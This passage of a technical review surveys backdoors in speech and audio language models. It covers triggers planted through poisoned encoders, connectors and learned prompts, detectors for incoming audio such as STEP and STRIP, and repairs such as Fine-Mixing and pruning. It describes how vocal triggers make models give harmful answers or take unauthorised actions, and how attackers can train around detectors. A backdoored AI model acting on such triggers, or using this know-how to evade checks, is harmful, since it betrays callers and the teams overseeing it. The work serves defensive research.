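Neither the variance nor the coefficient of variation measures how close the curves are. Both would be zero if the poisoned run's loss were exactly 2 points higher at every step. A low coefficient means that the gap between the curves is large compared with how much it fluctuates.

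The published values allow a rough estimate of the gap itself. The coefficient is negative in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and trigger, which can happen only if the researchers divided by the average with its sign. The average gap is then the standard deviation divided by the coefficient. For the noise trigger in MiniCPM-o, this gives

√0.0233/(−0.121) ≈ −1.26

This is the largest gap in the table, although its coefficient is the closest to zero, which should indicate the best-hidden attack. The other gaps are between about 0.03 and 0.41 in size. It is hard to tell whether these gaps are large without the loss values.

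The gap also doesn't show whether the model learned the backdoor. In Qwen2-Audio, the emotion trigger worked every time and the volume trigger worked 6.2% of the time, yet their estimated gaps were almost the same, at −0.22 and −0.23. The gaps may come from the text rather than the voice, because both poisoned datasets contained harmful answers where the clean one presumably had refusals, and some kinds of text are easier for a model to predict than others.

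Two clean runs with the examples in a different order would show how much the loss varies without poisoning. A team checking an unfamiliar dataset doesn't even have a clean version to compare with. The similar curves are therefore good evidence that someone who glances at the average loss won't notice an attack, but a more careful analysis of the loss might still reveal one.

A team could record the loss of each example separately. If 5% of the examples had a loss 1 point higher than the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05, but those examples would stand out in a ranked list. Poisoned examples could also have an unusually low loss if the trigger is easy to learn, so the team could listen to the examples at both ends of the list. Lin and colleagues don't report losses for individual examples, so it is unclear how well this would work for vocal triggers.

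### Backdoors that arrive inside a component

A product trained on clean data can still be poisoned if the team builds on someone else's encoder, connector or language model. Fortier and colleagues trained and combined these parts in different ways. The table shows how often the click produced the attacker's output.

| Source of the backdoor | Other components | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
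| All three trained on poisoned data | None | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Only the encoder trained on poisoned data | Clean and frozen | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector trained on poisoned data | Clean and frozen | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model trained on poisoned data | Clean and frozen | 0% | 57.1% |
| Reused poisoned encoder | Trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Reused poisoned connector | Trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
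| Reused poisoned language model | Trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the most dangerous place for this backdoor. Poisoning it was almost enough on its own to make the attack work, and it was the only reused component that still had a clear effect after the team trained the others on clean data. Ordinary performance did not reveal the problem, since the system recognized emotions correctly 67.4% of the time with the poisoned encoder, compared with 61.2% for a system that had never been poisoned.

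To find out why the backdoor survived in one task and disappeared in the others, the researchers compared the internal representations of 100 recordings per dataset with and without the click. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. At the output of the poisoned encoder, the similarity was 0.62 for transcription and 0.77 to 0.87 for the other tasks. At the output of the connector, which was trained on clean data, the pairs were almost identical again for transcription, age and gender, but the similarity for emotion was only 0.93.

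Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training erases a backdoor when the false output clearly contradicts the recording. For example, "This is a malicious sentence" is plainly the wrong transcript for someone saying something else. A false emotion label can remain plausible because it is harder to be certain whether a voice sounds angry or afraid. The results for transcription and gender fit this explanation well. Age fits less well because the clean system's guesses were off by about five years on average, which also leaves room for doubt. However, the age attack counted as successful only if the answer was exactly 25, so a smaller shift toward 25 would have gone unnoticed.

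If the explanation is right, a team should be most careful with features whose correct output is a matter of judgment, such as detecting a caller's mood or deciding which calls are urgent. Extending this to vocal triggers is an inference, because the trigger here was again the click.

A voice might also be a better trigger for transcription than a click. A single click affected too little of the transcript, so the researchers had to repeat it throughout the recording, whereas a speaker's voice or pace is present the whole time.

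### An encoder that fails in every task

A backdoor in an encoder can also survive training on clean transcription data if the attacker only wants the system to fail. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, tested this on HuBERT and WavLM, two speech encoders that developers adapt for many purposes. The attacker didn't know what the encoder would be used for and had no access to its original training data. The trigger was an everyday sound such as a siren or a barking dog.

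They adapted the HuBERT encoder to nine tasks, and the siren damaged all of them. These are four of the results:

| Task | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren | Clean encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate) | 11.4% | 98.4% | 14.4% |
| Keyword recognition (accuracy) | 94.3% | 28.0% | 93.3% |
| Speaker identification (accuracy) | 76.9% | 0.7% | 79.1% |
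| Emotion recognition (accuracy) | 61.3% | 34.7% | 61.2% |

This result seems to conflict with Fortier and colleagues' finding that their poisoned encoder had no effect on transcription after clean training. The difference is probably due to the attackers' goals. Fortier and colleagues wanted the model to output one particular sentence, so their attack depended on the later components continuing to turn the encoder's signal into that sentence. Yun and colleagues made the encoder discard the words by producing nearly the same representation whatever the person said, and later components can't recover those words even if they are trained on clean data.

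With a vocal trigger, such a backdoor might make a product fail whenever a caller sounded angry or had a certain accent. This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary bias, because many recognizers already do worse on some voices. A team with access to the encoder could check for a backdoor by recording 50 different sentences in both a calm and an angry voice, then comparing the encoder's representations of the sentences within each set. If the average similarity between sentences were 0.60 for calm speech and 0.99 for angry speech, the encoder would be discarding the words only when the speaker was angry. Nobody seems to have tried this as a test for vocal triggers, and it would miss a backdoor that changes the representation only slightly.

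Triggers that require a combination also work in practice. Yun and colleagues built one from a beep followed by a bark. The word error rate was 81.9% when the beep came first, 12.5% when the bark came first, and below 15% for either sound alone.

As a defense, removing 60% of the neurons reduced the word error rate on speech with the siren to 37.3%, but it doubled the error rate on clean speech to 23.4%. Retraining the whole system on at least 80 hours of labeled speech worked much better, though few teams have that much labeled speech for tasks other than transcription.

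The backdoor left one sign in ordinary use. Without any siren, the backdoored HuBERT encoder identified speakers correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the original. A team that tested only transcription would have missed this, because both encoders had the same word error rate. A downloaded encoder is therefore worth comparing with the original release on several tasks, including some the product doesn't need.

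### Connectors and learned prompts

Small components can carry backdoors too. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, poisoned only the connector in models that accept images, audio and text. When they used audio both to poison the connector and to activate the backdoor, two models produced the attacker's phrase at least 99.6% of the time. One of them, PandaGPT, never produced it on the clean inputs they tested. The activating recordings contained small alterations that the attacker had computed, so this attack is less of a threat than one that responds to an ordinary voice.

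The poisoned connector worked here because the customer used it unchanged with a frozen encoder and language model. In Fortier and colleagues' study, the reused connector had almost no effect after the encoder and language model were trained on clean data with the connector in place. A team therefore takes a greater risk if it uses a connector without further training.

The researchers describe the poisoned connectors as close to the clean ones. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.998 for a connector poisoned with images and above 0.97 for audio or text. Another measure gives a different impression:

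relative change = ‖W′ − W‖/‖W‖

where W is the clean connector's weights and W′ the poisoned one's. This was 6.4% for images, 23.8% for audio and 21.4% for text. A change of 23.8% is easy to detect if the team has the clean connector. But honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the size of the change doesn't reveal its purpose. Without a clean copy, the team can't calculate either number.

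A connector poisoned with images still responded to altered audio 99.2% of the time after 20 rounds of training on clean data. Removing 30% of the connector barely helped, leaving the rate at 99.0%. Removing 40% reduced the rate to 15.0% but also lowered the model's image-caption quality score from 0.185 to 0.165.

A learned prompt is a short list of numbers, found by training, that adapts a frozen model to a task. In *TrojanWave* (Hanif, Agro and colleagues, 2025), a poisoned prompt made an audio classifier give the attacker's label 93.19% of the time on average across 11 datasets. The model was unchanged, so checking its weights would not have revealed the attack. The triggers were faint computed changes to the sound, not changes in how someone spoke.

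Hanif and colleagues also propose repairing the prompt by training it further on a few clean examples while pushing it away from its original values. This reduced the attack's average success rate to 15.79% and barely changed the accuracy of a clean prompt, which went from 76.20% to 76.14%. The effect varied widely between datasets. The success rate fell from 100% to zero on CREMA-D, but only from 99.76% to 70.19% on RAVDESS.

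The repair needs clean examples with correct labels. These experiments used 16 per label, the same number the researchers used to train their ordinary prompts. A team with those examples can instead train its own prompt and discard the suspicious one, which is simpler and removes any doubt about where the prompt came from.

### An order of checks for a team adopting a component

Nobody has tested the following sequence of checks as a whole. It starts with the quick ones and leaves the slower ones for the components and data that still need them.

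1. List every part of the system, including the encoder, connector, language model, adapters and learned prompts, with its publisher and version. Compare each file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) with the one from the original publisher. A match rules out tampering by whoever passed the file on, but not by the publisher.
2. Replace the parts that are cheap to make. Training a new prompt takes a few examples, and training a new connector is far cheaper than training an encoder.
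3. If the training data is available, search the text for harmful answers, repeated transcripts and transcripts that are much too short for their recordings. Then run an independent recognizer on the audio and sort the differences by speaker.
4. Measure speaking rate, emotion, accent and speaker identity in the recordings, and compare the outputs for each. Use activation clustering afterward to look for links that these measurements missed, with several numbers of groups.
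5. Compare a reused encoder with the original release on several tasks and in several voices. If there is no original to compare with, use another encoder of similar quality and expect more innocent differences.
6. Train the full system on data that has passed these checks, then test every task the product performs with varied voices. A clean result in transcription isn't enough.

A team that receives a finished model without its training data or separate components can do little more than check the file and test the model's behavior. It can also ask the supplier for the results of steps 3 to 5, the names of the components, and the sources of the training data. If the supplier can't provide these, the team should test the model more thoroughly with varied voices before giving it access to payments or customer accounts.

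## Screening incoming audio for triggers

A team that can't rule out a backdoor before deploying a model can still screen each incoming recording with an input detector. The detector sends altered copies of the recording to the model and looks for an unusual pattern in the answers. Many detectors need neither the training data nor the model's internal states, so they also work for customers who can reach the model only over the internet.

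Researchers designed most of these detectors for images and text, where a trigger is often a small patch or an odd word. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes triggers spread across an image as a substantially harder problem than patches. For text, *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) describes detectors that look for words with a disproportionate influence on the output. A sad or hurried voice runs through the whole utterance, so it can't be removed by covering a patch or deleting a word.

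### Assumptions that a voice can break

STRIP assumes that a trigger dominates any mixture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, illustrate this with a tampered network that reads handwritten digits and outputs 7 whenever a small square appears in the corner. If you blend a clean picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the network's answers vary. If the 8 has the square, the answer is 7 every time. STRIP measures the variation as average entropy:

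H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of mixtures, and yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i for mixture n. A mixture adds 0 to the sum if the model gives one label all the probability, and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two labels, so a low H is suspicious.

STRIP can detect a trigger that covers the whole picture, but only if the trigger survives the mixing. It made no errors on a cartoon figure laid faintly over the whole picture. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP's AUROC was 47.5%, no better than guessing, on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. The warp bends the picture rather than adding an object to it, so blending in an unwarped picture can destroy the trigger. Similarly, a sad voice mixed with a cheerful one may no longer sound sad to the model.

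NEO is designed for triggers that sit in one place. *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for images, where it covers random areas with the picture's dominant color and checks whether the model's answer changes. The audio version covers 100-millisecond stretches with noise. That could remove a short click, but in a three-second sentence spoken angrily, it leaves about 97% of the angry speech intact.

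SCALE-UP assumes that a trigger keeps its effect as the input grows stronger. It multiplies all the pixel values by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and calculates

SPC = number of scaled copies with the original label / number of scaled copies

As pictures become overexposed, the labels of clean ones tend to change, while triggered ones tend to keep the attacker's label. On images, this test detected even WaNet, with an AUROC of about 92%. Many speech models, however, first rescale each recording to a standard range, which cancels the multiplication and may also have cancelled the volume trigger in Lin and colleagues' study. The scaled copies then become identical, so clean and triggered speech both get the maximum score. Even without rescaling, making a recording of a sad voice louder doesn't make the voice sadder.

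TeCo, the detection method in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is based on the assumption that triggers resist some kinds of damage much better than others. It applies 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does, and then takes the standard deviation of those levels. With five kinds of corruption, levels of 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3 give 0.49, which suggests a clean input, while 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6 give 2.45, which suggests a trigger. TeCo doesn't require the trigger to be in one place, though clean inputs must change label at similar levels across the kinds of corruption. Clean speech may not meet this condition, because a model that copes well with noise can still do badly with echo.

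### How STEP tests a recording

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks speech for two signs of a trigger. Some triggers still produce the attacker's label when the original speech is barely recognizable. Others stop working after a slight distortion that shouldn't affect the answer. The detector needs only the model's label for each recording, not its probabilities.

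To find triggers that are too strong, STEP mixes the recording x with a random clean recording:

x̃ = αx + (1 − α)x_random

It mixes x with five random recordings at each of three values of α. For each value, it calculates the share of mixtures whose label differs from that of x. A clean recording's label should change often, especially when α is small.

To find triggers that are too fragile, STEP makes 11 distorted copies of the incoming audio that keep the words and the speaker recognizable. The distortions include added noise, room echo, a filter that removes high frequencies, and small speed changes. If a distortion breaks the trigger, the model switches from the attacker's label to the correct one. For each copy, STEP records 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

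The defender does the same with a set of clean recordings and trains two simple anomaly detectors on the results, one for mixing and one for distortion. Neither ever receives a triggered example. STEP rescales their scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

s = (1 − β)·s_distortion + β·s_mixing

β = (1/σ²_mixing) / (1/σ²_distortion + 1/σ²_mixing)

σ² is how much a score varies among clean recordings, so the steadier score counts for more. If the variance is 0.01 for distortion and 0.03 for mixing, β is 33.3/133.3 = 0.25. Here are three invented recordings with that weight:

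| Recording | Share of labels changed when the original makes up 70%, 50% and 30% of the mixture | Labels changed by 11 distortions | Mixing score | Distortion score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Added tone | 0, 0, 0.2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Emotional trigger | 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, STEP would flag the emotional trigger because distortion stops it from working. It would flag the tone only because both scores are raised. If either score were 0.2, as it is for the clean recording, the combined score would be below 0.5. In practice, the defender sets the threshold so that STEP flags a chosen share of clean recordings.

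### Results on an emotional trigger

Wang and colleagues planted seven kinds of trigger in a network that identifies 251 speakers from audiobook recordings. One was an emotional trigger based on EmoBack, the attack that Schoof and colleagues had built from acted speech. The results for that trigger, and the averages over all seven, were:

| Detector | AUROC, emotion | Equal error rate, emotion | AUROC, average of seven triggers |
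|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | 97.65% | 6.78% | 97.92% |
| STRIP | 76.56% | 29.67% | 90.39% |
| NEO | 50.16% | 49.84% | 49.56% |
| SCALE-UP | 50.01% | 49.99% | 50.01% |
| TeCo | 13.02% | 86.45% | 22.82% |

STRIP detected added tones and everyday sounds almost perfectly, so its weakness is specific to some triggers. SCALE-UP's failure depends on how the model prepares its audio. In a separate test on a speaker-verification system that didn't rescale each recording, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%, though the trigger was equivalent to a steady tone rather than an emotion.

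TeCo's 13.02% on emotion is far worse than guessing, which means its score is informative but backwards. Reversing the score would give 86.98%, but it would also reduce TeCo's 85.36% on an ultrasonic tone to 14.64%, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which direction to use. Wang and colleagues think the distortions disturbed clean speech more than they disturbed the triggers. The implementation may also have contributed. They describe TeCo as flagging inputs whose labels are unusually consistent under corruption, while Liu and colleagues designed it to flag inputs whose robustness is unusually uneven.

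Used alone, distortion detected the emotional trigger far better than mixing did, with an AUROC of 94.37% compared with 56.61%. Adding mixing to distortion raised the AUROC but slightly worsened the equal error rate, from 6.60% to 6.78%. For a steady tone, mixing worked better, with an AUROC of 99.84% compared with 89.52% for distortion.

Distortion breaks the emotional trigger surprisingly easily, given that a sad voice still sounds sad over a bad connection. The network had probably learned to detect traces left by editing software. The audiobook corpus has no set of sentences acted in several emotions, and Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as "prosodic modification", so they presumably altered ordinary recordings. Filtering or resampling could then remove those traces while leaving the sadness audible. If so, STEP may do much worse when the trigger is a speaker's real sadness.

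Krčo and colleagues' results also suggest this. Moderate noise and echo reduced the success rate of their Judi Dench trigger by less than ten percentage points, so the model would still give the attacker's output for most of those distorted copies. STEP would then have to rely on mixing, which barely worked for emotion. Nobody seems to have tested STEP on a natural voice or a simple change of speaking rate.

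Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger can't easily evade both tests, because one that survives distortion has to be present throughout the signal and so would tend to dominate a mixture. But a person's voice is present throughout a recording and may still not dominate when someone else talks over it. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also train against it. When Guo and colleagues tested this, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 46.7%, though random noise disabled the altered trigger much more easily.

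The STEP experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, compared with 5% in Lin and colleagues' main attack. It is unclear how this difference affects the results, because a weaker backdoor might be easier to break with distortion but harder to find by mixing. STEP also worked on other classifiers, but it made more errors when both the network and the task changed. Its average equal error rates were 10.6% and 11.7% for two networks that recognize spoken commands.

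STEP needs 26 extra queries for each recording (15 mixtures and 11 distortions). Running them in parallel shortens the wait, but a product with a million calls a day would still have to process 26 million extra recordings. If the model can take actions, the extra queries have to run in a simulated account, or a caller who asked for one payment could end up making many.

### What an alarm means when triggers are rare

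A detector with a 6.78% equal error rate may sound good enough to use. But suppose that 100 of a million recordings contain the trigger. At the threshold where both error rates are 6.78%, the results would be:

- triggers caught: 100 × (1 − 0.0678) ≈ 93
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.0678 ≈ 67,800

Only one alarm in about 730 would be real. If a reviewer spent one minute on each alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 1,100 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but AUROC and the equal error rate don't show how many triggers the detector would still catch at that threshold.

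The false alarm rate could also be higher in a real product, because the clean recordings in these experiments came from people reading audiobooks, while callers have background noise, cheap microphones and strong feelings. The clean reference set should come from the product's own callers and include angry, sad and hurried speech. If the references are all calm, the detector may flag callers just for being upset.

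Screening only the requests that could do serious damage can make the alarms more useful. If 2,000 recordings asked for a payment, including the 100 triggered ones, the detector would catch about 93 of those 100 and raise about 129 false alarms, so 42% of the alarms would be real. A person could review all 222 alarms in an afternoon.

A team can also look for patterns across alarms. If all 100 triggered recordings came from one caller, the detector would flag about 93 of them, compared with about seven out of 100 for an ordinary caller. That caller would stand out even among 67,800 false alarms. A caller with a poor connection might stand out too, so the team would next compare the flagged caller's transcripts with those of an independent recognizer.

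### Removing everything except speech

A product can alter every recording before the model receives it, instead of flagging suspicious ones. A voice activity detector finds the parts of a recording that contain speech so the product can discard the rest. Lin and colleagues tested one, Silero-VAD, on their backdoored audio language models. The table shows how often each trigger still worked.

| Trigger | No filter, average | With filter, average | Qwen2-Audio, with filter | Qwen2.5-Omni, with filter | MiniCPM-o, with filter |
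|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Speed | 100% | 83.3% | 55.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 35.0% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 15.0% | 42.2% | 68.0% |

The filter works well against this kind of noise but poorly against triggers in the voice itself, such as speed and emotion. It reduced those moderately on average, but most of the improvement came from Qwen2-Audio, and it did almost nothing in the other two models. Cutting out pauses changes the rhythm of a recording, and the backdoors in Qwen2-Audio may have depended more on rhythm. An attacker could probably get around the filter by training on filtered recordings.

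The result for noise is surprisingly good, because a filter that only cuts out the gaps between words leaves any noise that overlaps with the words. Either the models had learned to react to noise in the gaps, or the filter did more than cut them out. The same filter might not remove a sound that plays only while someone is talking.

Voice activity detection disadvantages people who speak quietly, as the whispered recordings in Mansoor and colleagues' study showed, but it is still useful in an investigation. If a strange answer disappears when the team removes everything except speech, the trigger was probably an added sound. If the answer stays the same, the team should examine the words and the voice.

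### Disguising the speaker

Voice anonymization changes a recording so that listeners and software can't match it to the speaker. Krčo and colleagues tested two anonymization methods on backdoors activated by the voices of Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. McAdams shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but keeps the speaker's rhythm, pace and intonation. ASR-BN generates a new recording of the same words in a different voice.

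Without anonymization, the backdoors in Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B worked 42% to 66% of the time. Anonymizing the audio with McAdams reduced this to 3.4% to 12.9%, and ASR-BN reduced it to at most 0.6%. Both methods protect much less against an attacker who prepared for anonymization when training the backdoor.

Even at 3.4%, the chance of at least one activation over 50 independent requests would be about 82%.

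These tests covered only backdoors that respond to a particular person. McAdams would probably do little against a speed trigger, because it doesn't change the pace, and it might leave much of an emotional trigger intact. ASR-BN could remove more, depending on how much of the original delivery the new recording keeps. The most thorough version would transcribe each request and have a synthesizer read it in one neutral voice, so the audio language model would never receive the caller's tone or identity. But the product would lose the benefits of that information, and a backdoor in the speech recognizer could still change the transcript.

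### What counts as a changed answer

STEP's results come from models that choose a label or accept or reject a speaker, so a change in output is easy to detect. An audio language model can word the same answer in many ways, and a recognizer may spell a name differently after a little noise, so comparing their outputs word for word would make almost every recording look fragile.

For recognizers, Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the transcripts are, for instance by the share of characters that differ. This would work when a backdoor replaces everything someone says with "I am hacked". But a single inserted "not" would barely change this measure, just as it barely changes word error rate. The comparison should instead count changes in meaning, such as a "not" that appears in the original transcript but is missing from the transcripts of most distorted copies.

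For an audio language model, the label could be the type of answer, such as a refusal or a harmful answer. For requests that lead to an action, the label could be the action and its details. If the model transfers $5,000 after the original recording but no money after nine of the 11 distorted copies, the label has changed for those nine, however the model words its reply.

Mixing is harder to adapt to backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. A backdoor that produces a fixed phrase may still work when a second voice drowns out the request. But if mixing makes a harmful request unintelligible, the model can't answer it, whether or not the trigger still works, so low stability under mixing would not be evidence for or against a trigger.

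Distortion may not always make triggered answers less stable, either. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that, in models that describe images, triggered answers stayed unusually constant when the image changed in ways that didn't affect its meaning. Some triggers may make answers less stable and others more stable, so a detector for free-form speech should treat both unusually high and unusually low stability as suspicious.

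The team should play each original recording to the model several times to measure how stable ordinary answers are, because sampling alone can change an answer. The clean references should also include borderline requests, which an untampered model may refuse one time and answer the next. Without them, the detector would flag borderline requests whether or not they contained a trigger.

### Rewording the prompt instead of altering the audio

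Many audio language models receive a written instruction along with the recording, so a defender can check for a trigger by changing the text and leaving the recording unchanged. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach with images in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*. They found that when a picture contains a trigger, a backdoored model reacts much less than usual to changes in the written prompt, and its confidence stays unusually steady. Their detector changes the prompt's meaning and measures both effects.

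A tester could screen a recording by giving it to the model with four different instructions: transcribe it, translate it into French, name the language, and count the questions. An untampered model should give four different answers. If the model writes "I am hacked" each time, something in the recording is overriding the instructions. This test suits voice triggers because it doesn't depend on where the trigger is in the recording or whether noise would disrupt it.

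A translation test could miss a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, because the model might still translate such a request normally. The tester could instead add a strict instruction to refuse anything dangerous. Safety prompts sharply increased refusals in AOR-Bench, so a recording that still gets a harmful answer under such a prompt should be investigated further. Repeating the request in a neutral voice would show whether the voice is responsible.

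Nobody seems to have tried this on speech, and it may not transfer. Krčo and colleagues suspect that the written prompt weakens the link between voice and output in audio language models, and they explain the many false activations in the two Qwen models this way. If they are right, the prompt would still affect a triggered model's output, and rewording the prompt would reveal less than it does with images. The method also doesn't suit a recognizer such as Whisper, which has no general instruction to reword. Measuring confidence requires the model's probabilities, which a voice product may not provide.

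A first experiment could use existing backdoored models. Researchers would play each one 100 triggered and 100 clean recordings with the same five prompts and compare how much the answers change. They would also need to test an untampered copy of each model, because some models follow written instructions poorly regardless of the voice.

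## Removing a trigger from a trained model

A team that finds or suspects a vocal trigger can replace the model or try to repair it. Repair is attractive when no clean copy is available, or when the model has had a lot of useful training since the clean copy was made. Results for speech models are uneven. In one model, the same repair removed an emotional trigger but left a speed trigger almost intact.

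### Three repairs and what they require

*Clean fine-tuning* continues to train the suspect model on correct examples in the hope of removing the backdoor. The team needs access to the model's weights and trusted data, but not a clean model or any knowledge of the trigger. For models that take images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) makes two passes over 1,000 clean examples. The examples have to suit the suspected behavior. If a backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, the team needs harmful requests paired with refusals, as in the fine-tuning baseline of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026).

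*Fine-Mixing* combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

θ_mixed = λ·θ_suspect + (1 − λ)·θ_clean

A defender can try to remove a trigger by mixing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, using (1 − λ)θ_clean + λθ_suspect. If Δ is the change made by later training, so that θ_suspect = θ_clean + Δ, the mixture equals θ_clean + λΔ. With λ = 0.5, it keeps half of every weight change, from both the backdoor and useful training. The clean model must have the same structure and normally the same origin, because averaging two independently trained networks usually produces one that performs badly. The defender may also need clean data to restore lost performance.

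*Pruning* removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs don't. It requires clean data to measure activity and a limit on how much performance can be lost. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models* tries removing between 10% and 95% of the neurons and chooses the largest share that lowers clean performance by no more than 2.5%. It then fine-tunes the pruned model, a combination called fine-pruning.

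### Fine-Mixing by trigger and model

Lin and colleagues tried Fine-Mixing on their backdoored audio language models. The table shows how often each trigger worked before and after the repair, and how many harmful requests the repaired model refused when the trigger was absent.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio: trigger success | Clean refusals after | MiniCPM-o: trigger success | Clean refusals after | Qwen2.5-Omni: trigger success | Clean refusals after |
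|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 100% → 0% | 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% | 100% → 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Speed | 100% → 65.0% | 100% | 100% → 94.2% | 91.7% | 100% → 23.0% | 13.2% |
| Noise | 82.0% → 0% | 100% | 86.0% → 92.8% | 92.6% | 98.0% → 0% | 1.7% |
| Accent | 34.3% → 9.6% | 100% | 78.2% → 79.6% | 100% | 40.7% → 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Volume | 6.2% → 0% | 86.5% | 3.4% → 0% | 94.4% | 5.2% → 0% | 22.0% |

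Fine-Mixing eliminated the emotional trigger in Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o, and both models still refused every clean harmful request. The speed trigger was much harder to remove. In MiniCPM-o, the noise and accent triggers worked slightly more often after Fine-Mixing than before.

The low trigger success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni are not evidence that the repair worked. The model's clean refusals fell to between 0.1% and 22.0% (the paper's text gives "below 15%", but the result for volume is higher), which Lin and colleagues attribute to hallucinations and irrelevant answers. A model that answers with nonsense can't give a harmful answer, so its trigger success rate falls whether or not the backdoor remains.

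This also affects the averages. After the repair, the speed trigger worked 60.7% of the time across all three models, but 79.6% in the two that still functioned.

It is unclear why emotion and speed responded so differently. Both had worked every time, and emotion had needed the least poisoned data, so a trigger that is easy to plant isn't necessarily hard to remove. Two triggers with a 100% success rate can also differ in strength, because the rate can't rise further however strongly the model has learned the rule.

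A model that refused every request would also score 100% for clean refusals, so a product team would have to test responses to harmless requests separately.

### Clean fine-tuning against one person's voice

Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned models with speaker-activated backdoors on three clean datasets. One was VoxPopuli, which shared no data with the attack. The other two came from VoxCeleb, with and without recordings of the target. These are the trigger success rates:

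| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Fine-tuning Whisper-medium on any of the three datasets nearly eliminated the backdoor. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, only fine-tuning on recordings of the target did so for both people. According to the paper's limitations section, the backdoor does not survive clean fine-tuning, which is true of Whisper-medium but not of the Qwen model.

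Even the 2.3% left in Whisper-medium gives a 69% chance of at least one activation in 50 independent requests.

The comparison measures only trigger success, not how the repair affected ordinary transcription. It also covers only two targets, too few to show why Naomi Watts' voice was harder to remove as a trigger than Dev Patel's.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyze why clean training sometimes leaves a backdoor in place. Let L_b be the model's loss on triggered examples with the attacker's output, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor, and let L_c be its loss on clean examples. After one small training step of size η on clean data,

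L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η·(∇L_b · ∇L_c)

Each gradient gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

This may explain why recordings of the target helped so much in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. A correct transcript of Naomi Watts's speech directly contradicts the planted rule, while one of someone else's speech may be mostly unrelated to it. A team that doesn't know whose voice is the trigger can't deliberately include that person's recordings, but it can vary the speakers, emotions, speeds and accents in the clean data as much as possible.

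Older results for speech classifiers also vary by task. In *Fake the Real*, clean fine-tuning halved the success rate of a converted-voice trigger in a command recognizer but barely affected it in a speaker recognizer, even after 20 passes through the data. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, the pitch trigger and the converted-voice trigger each still worked more than 45% of the time after fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean training data.

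### Pruning against emotional triggers

Schoof and colleagues pruned their backdoored speaker-identification networks but did not have time for the fine-tuning that normally follows. They varied the share of neurons removed from each layer and the share of convolutional layers pruned, starting from the last one.

Pruning only the last layer had little effect in some preliminary tests. Removing a few neurons from each of many layers worked best. With surprised speech as the trigger, this lowered the trigger's success rate by about 40% while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. A trigger that originally worked 90% of the time would still work about half the time, whether the 40% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. Removing more neurons reduced clean accuracy along with trigger success.

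Neutral speech was harder to remove as a trigger. Schoof and colleagues suggest that neutral speech produces substantial activity in the network, so pruning doesn't remove the neurons that respond to it. The same problem could affect other vocal triggers. If the clean data includes sad callers, the neurons that respond to sadness are active and pruning keeps them. If the data has no sad callers, pruning may remove those neurons, but the model may then do worse with callers who are sad.

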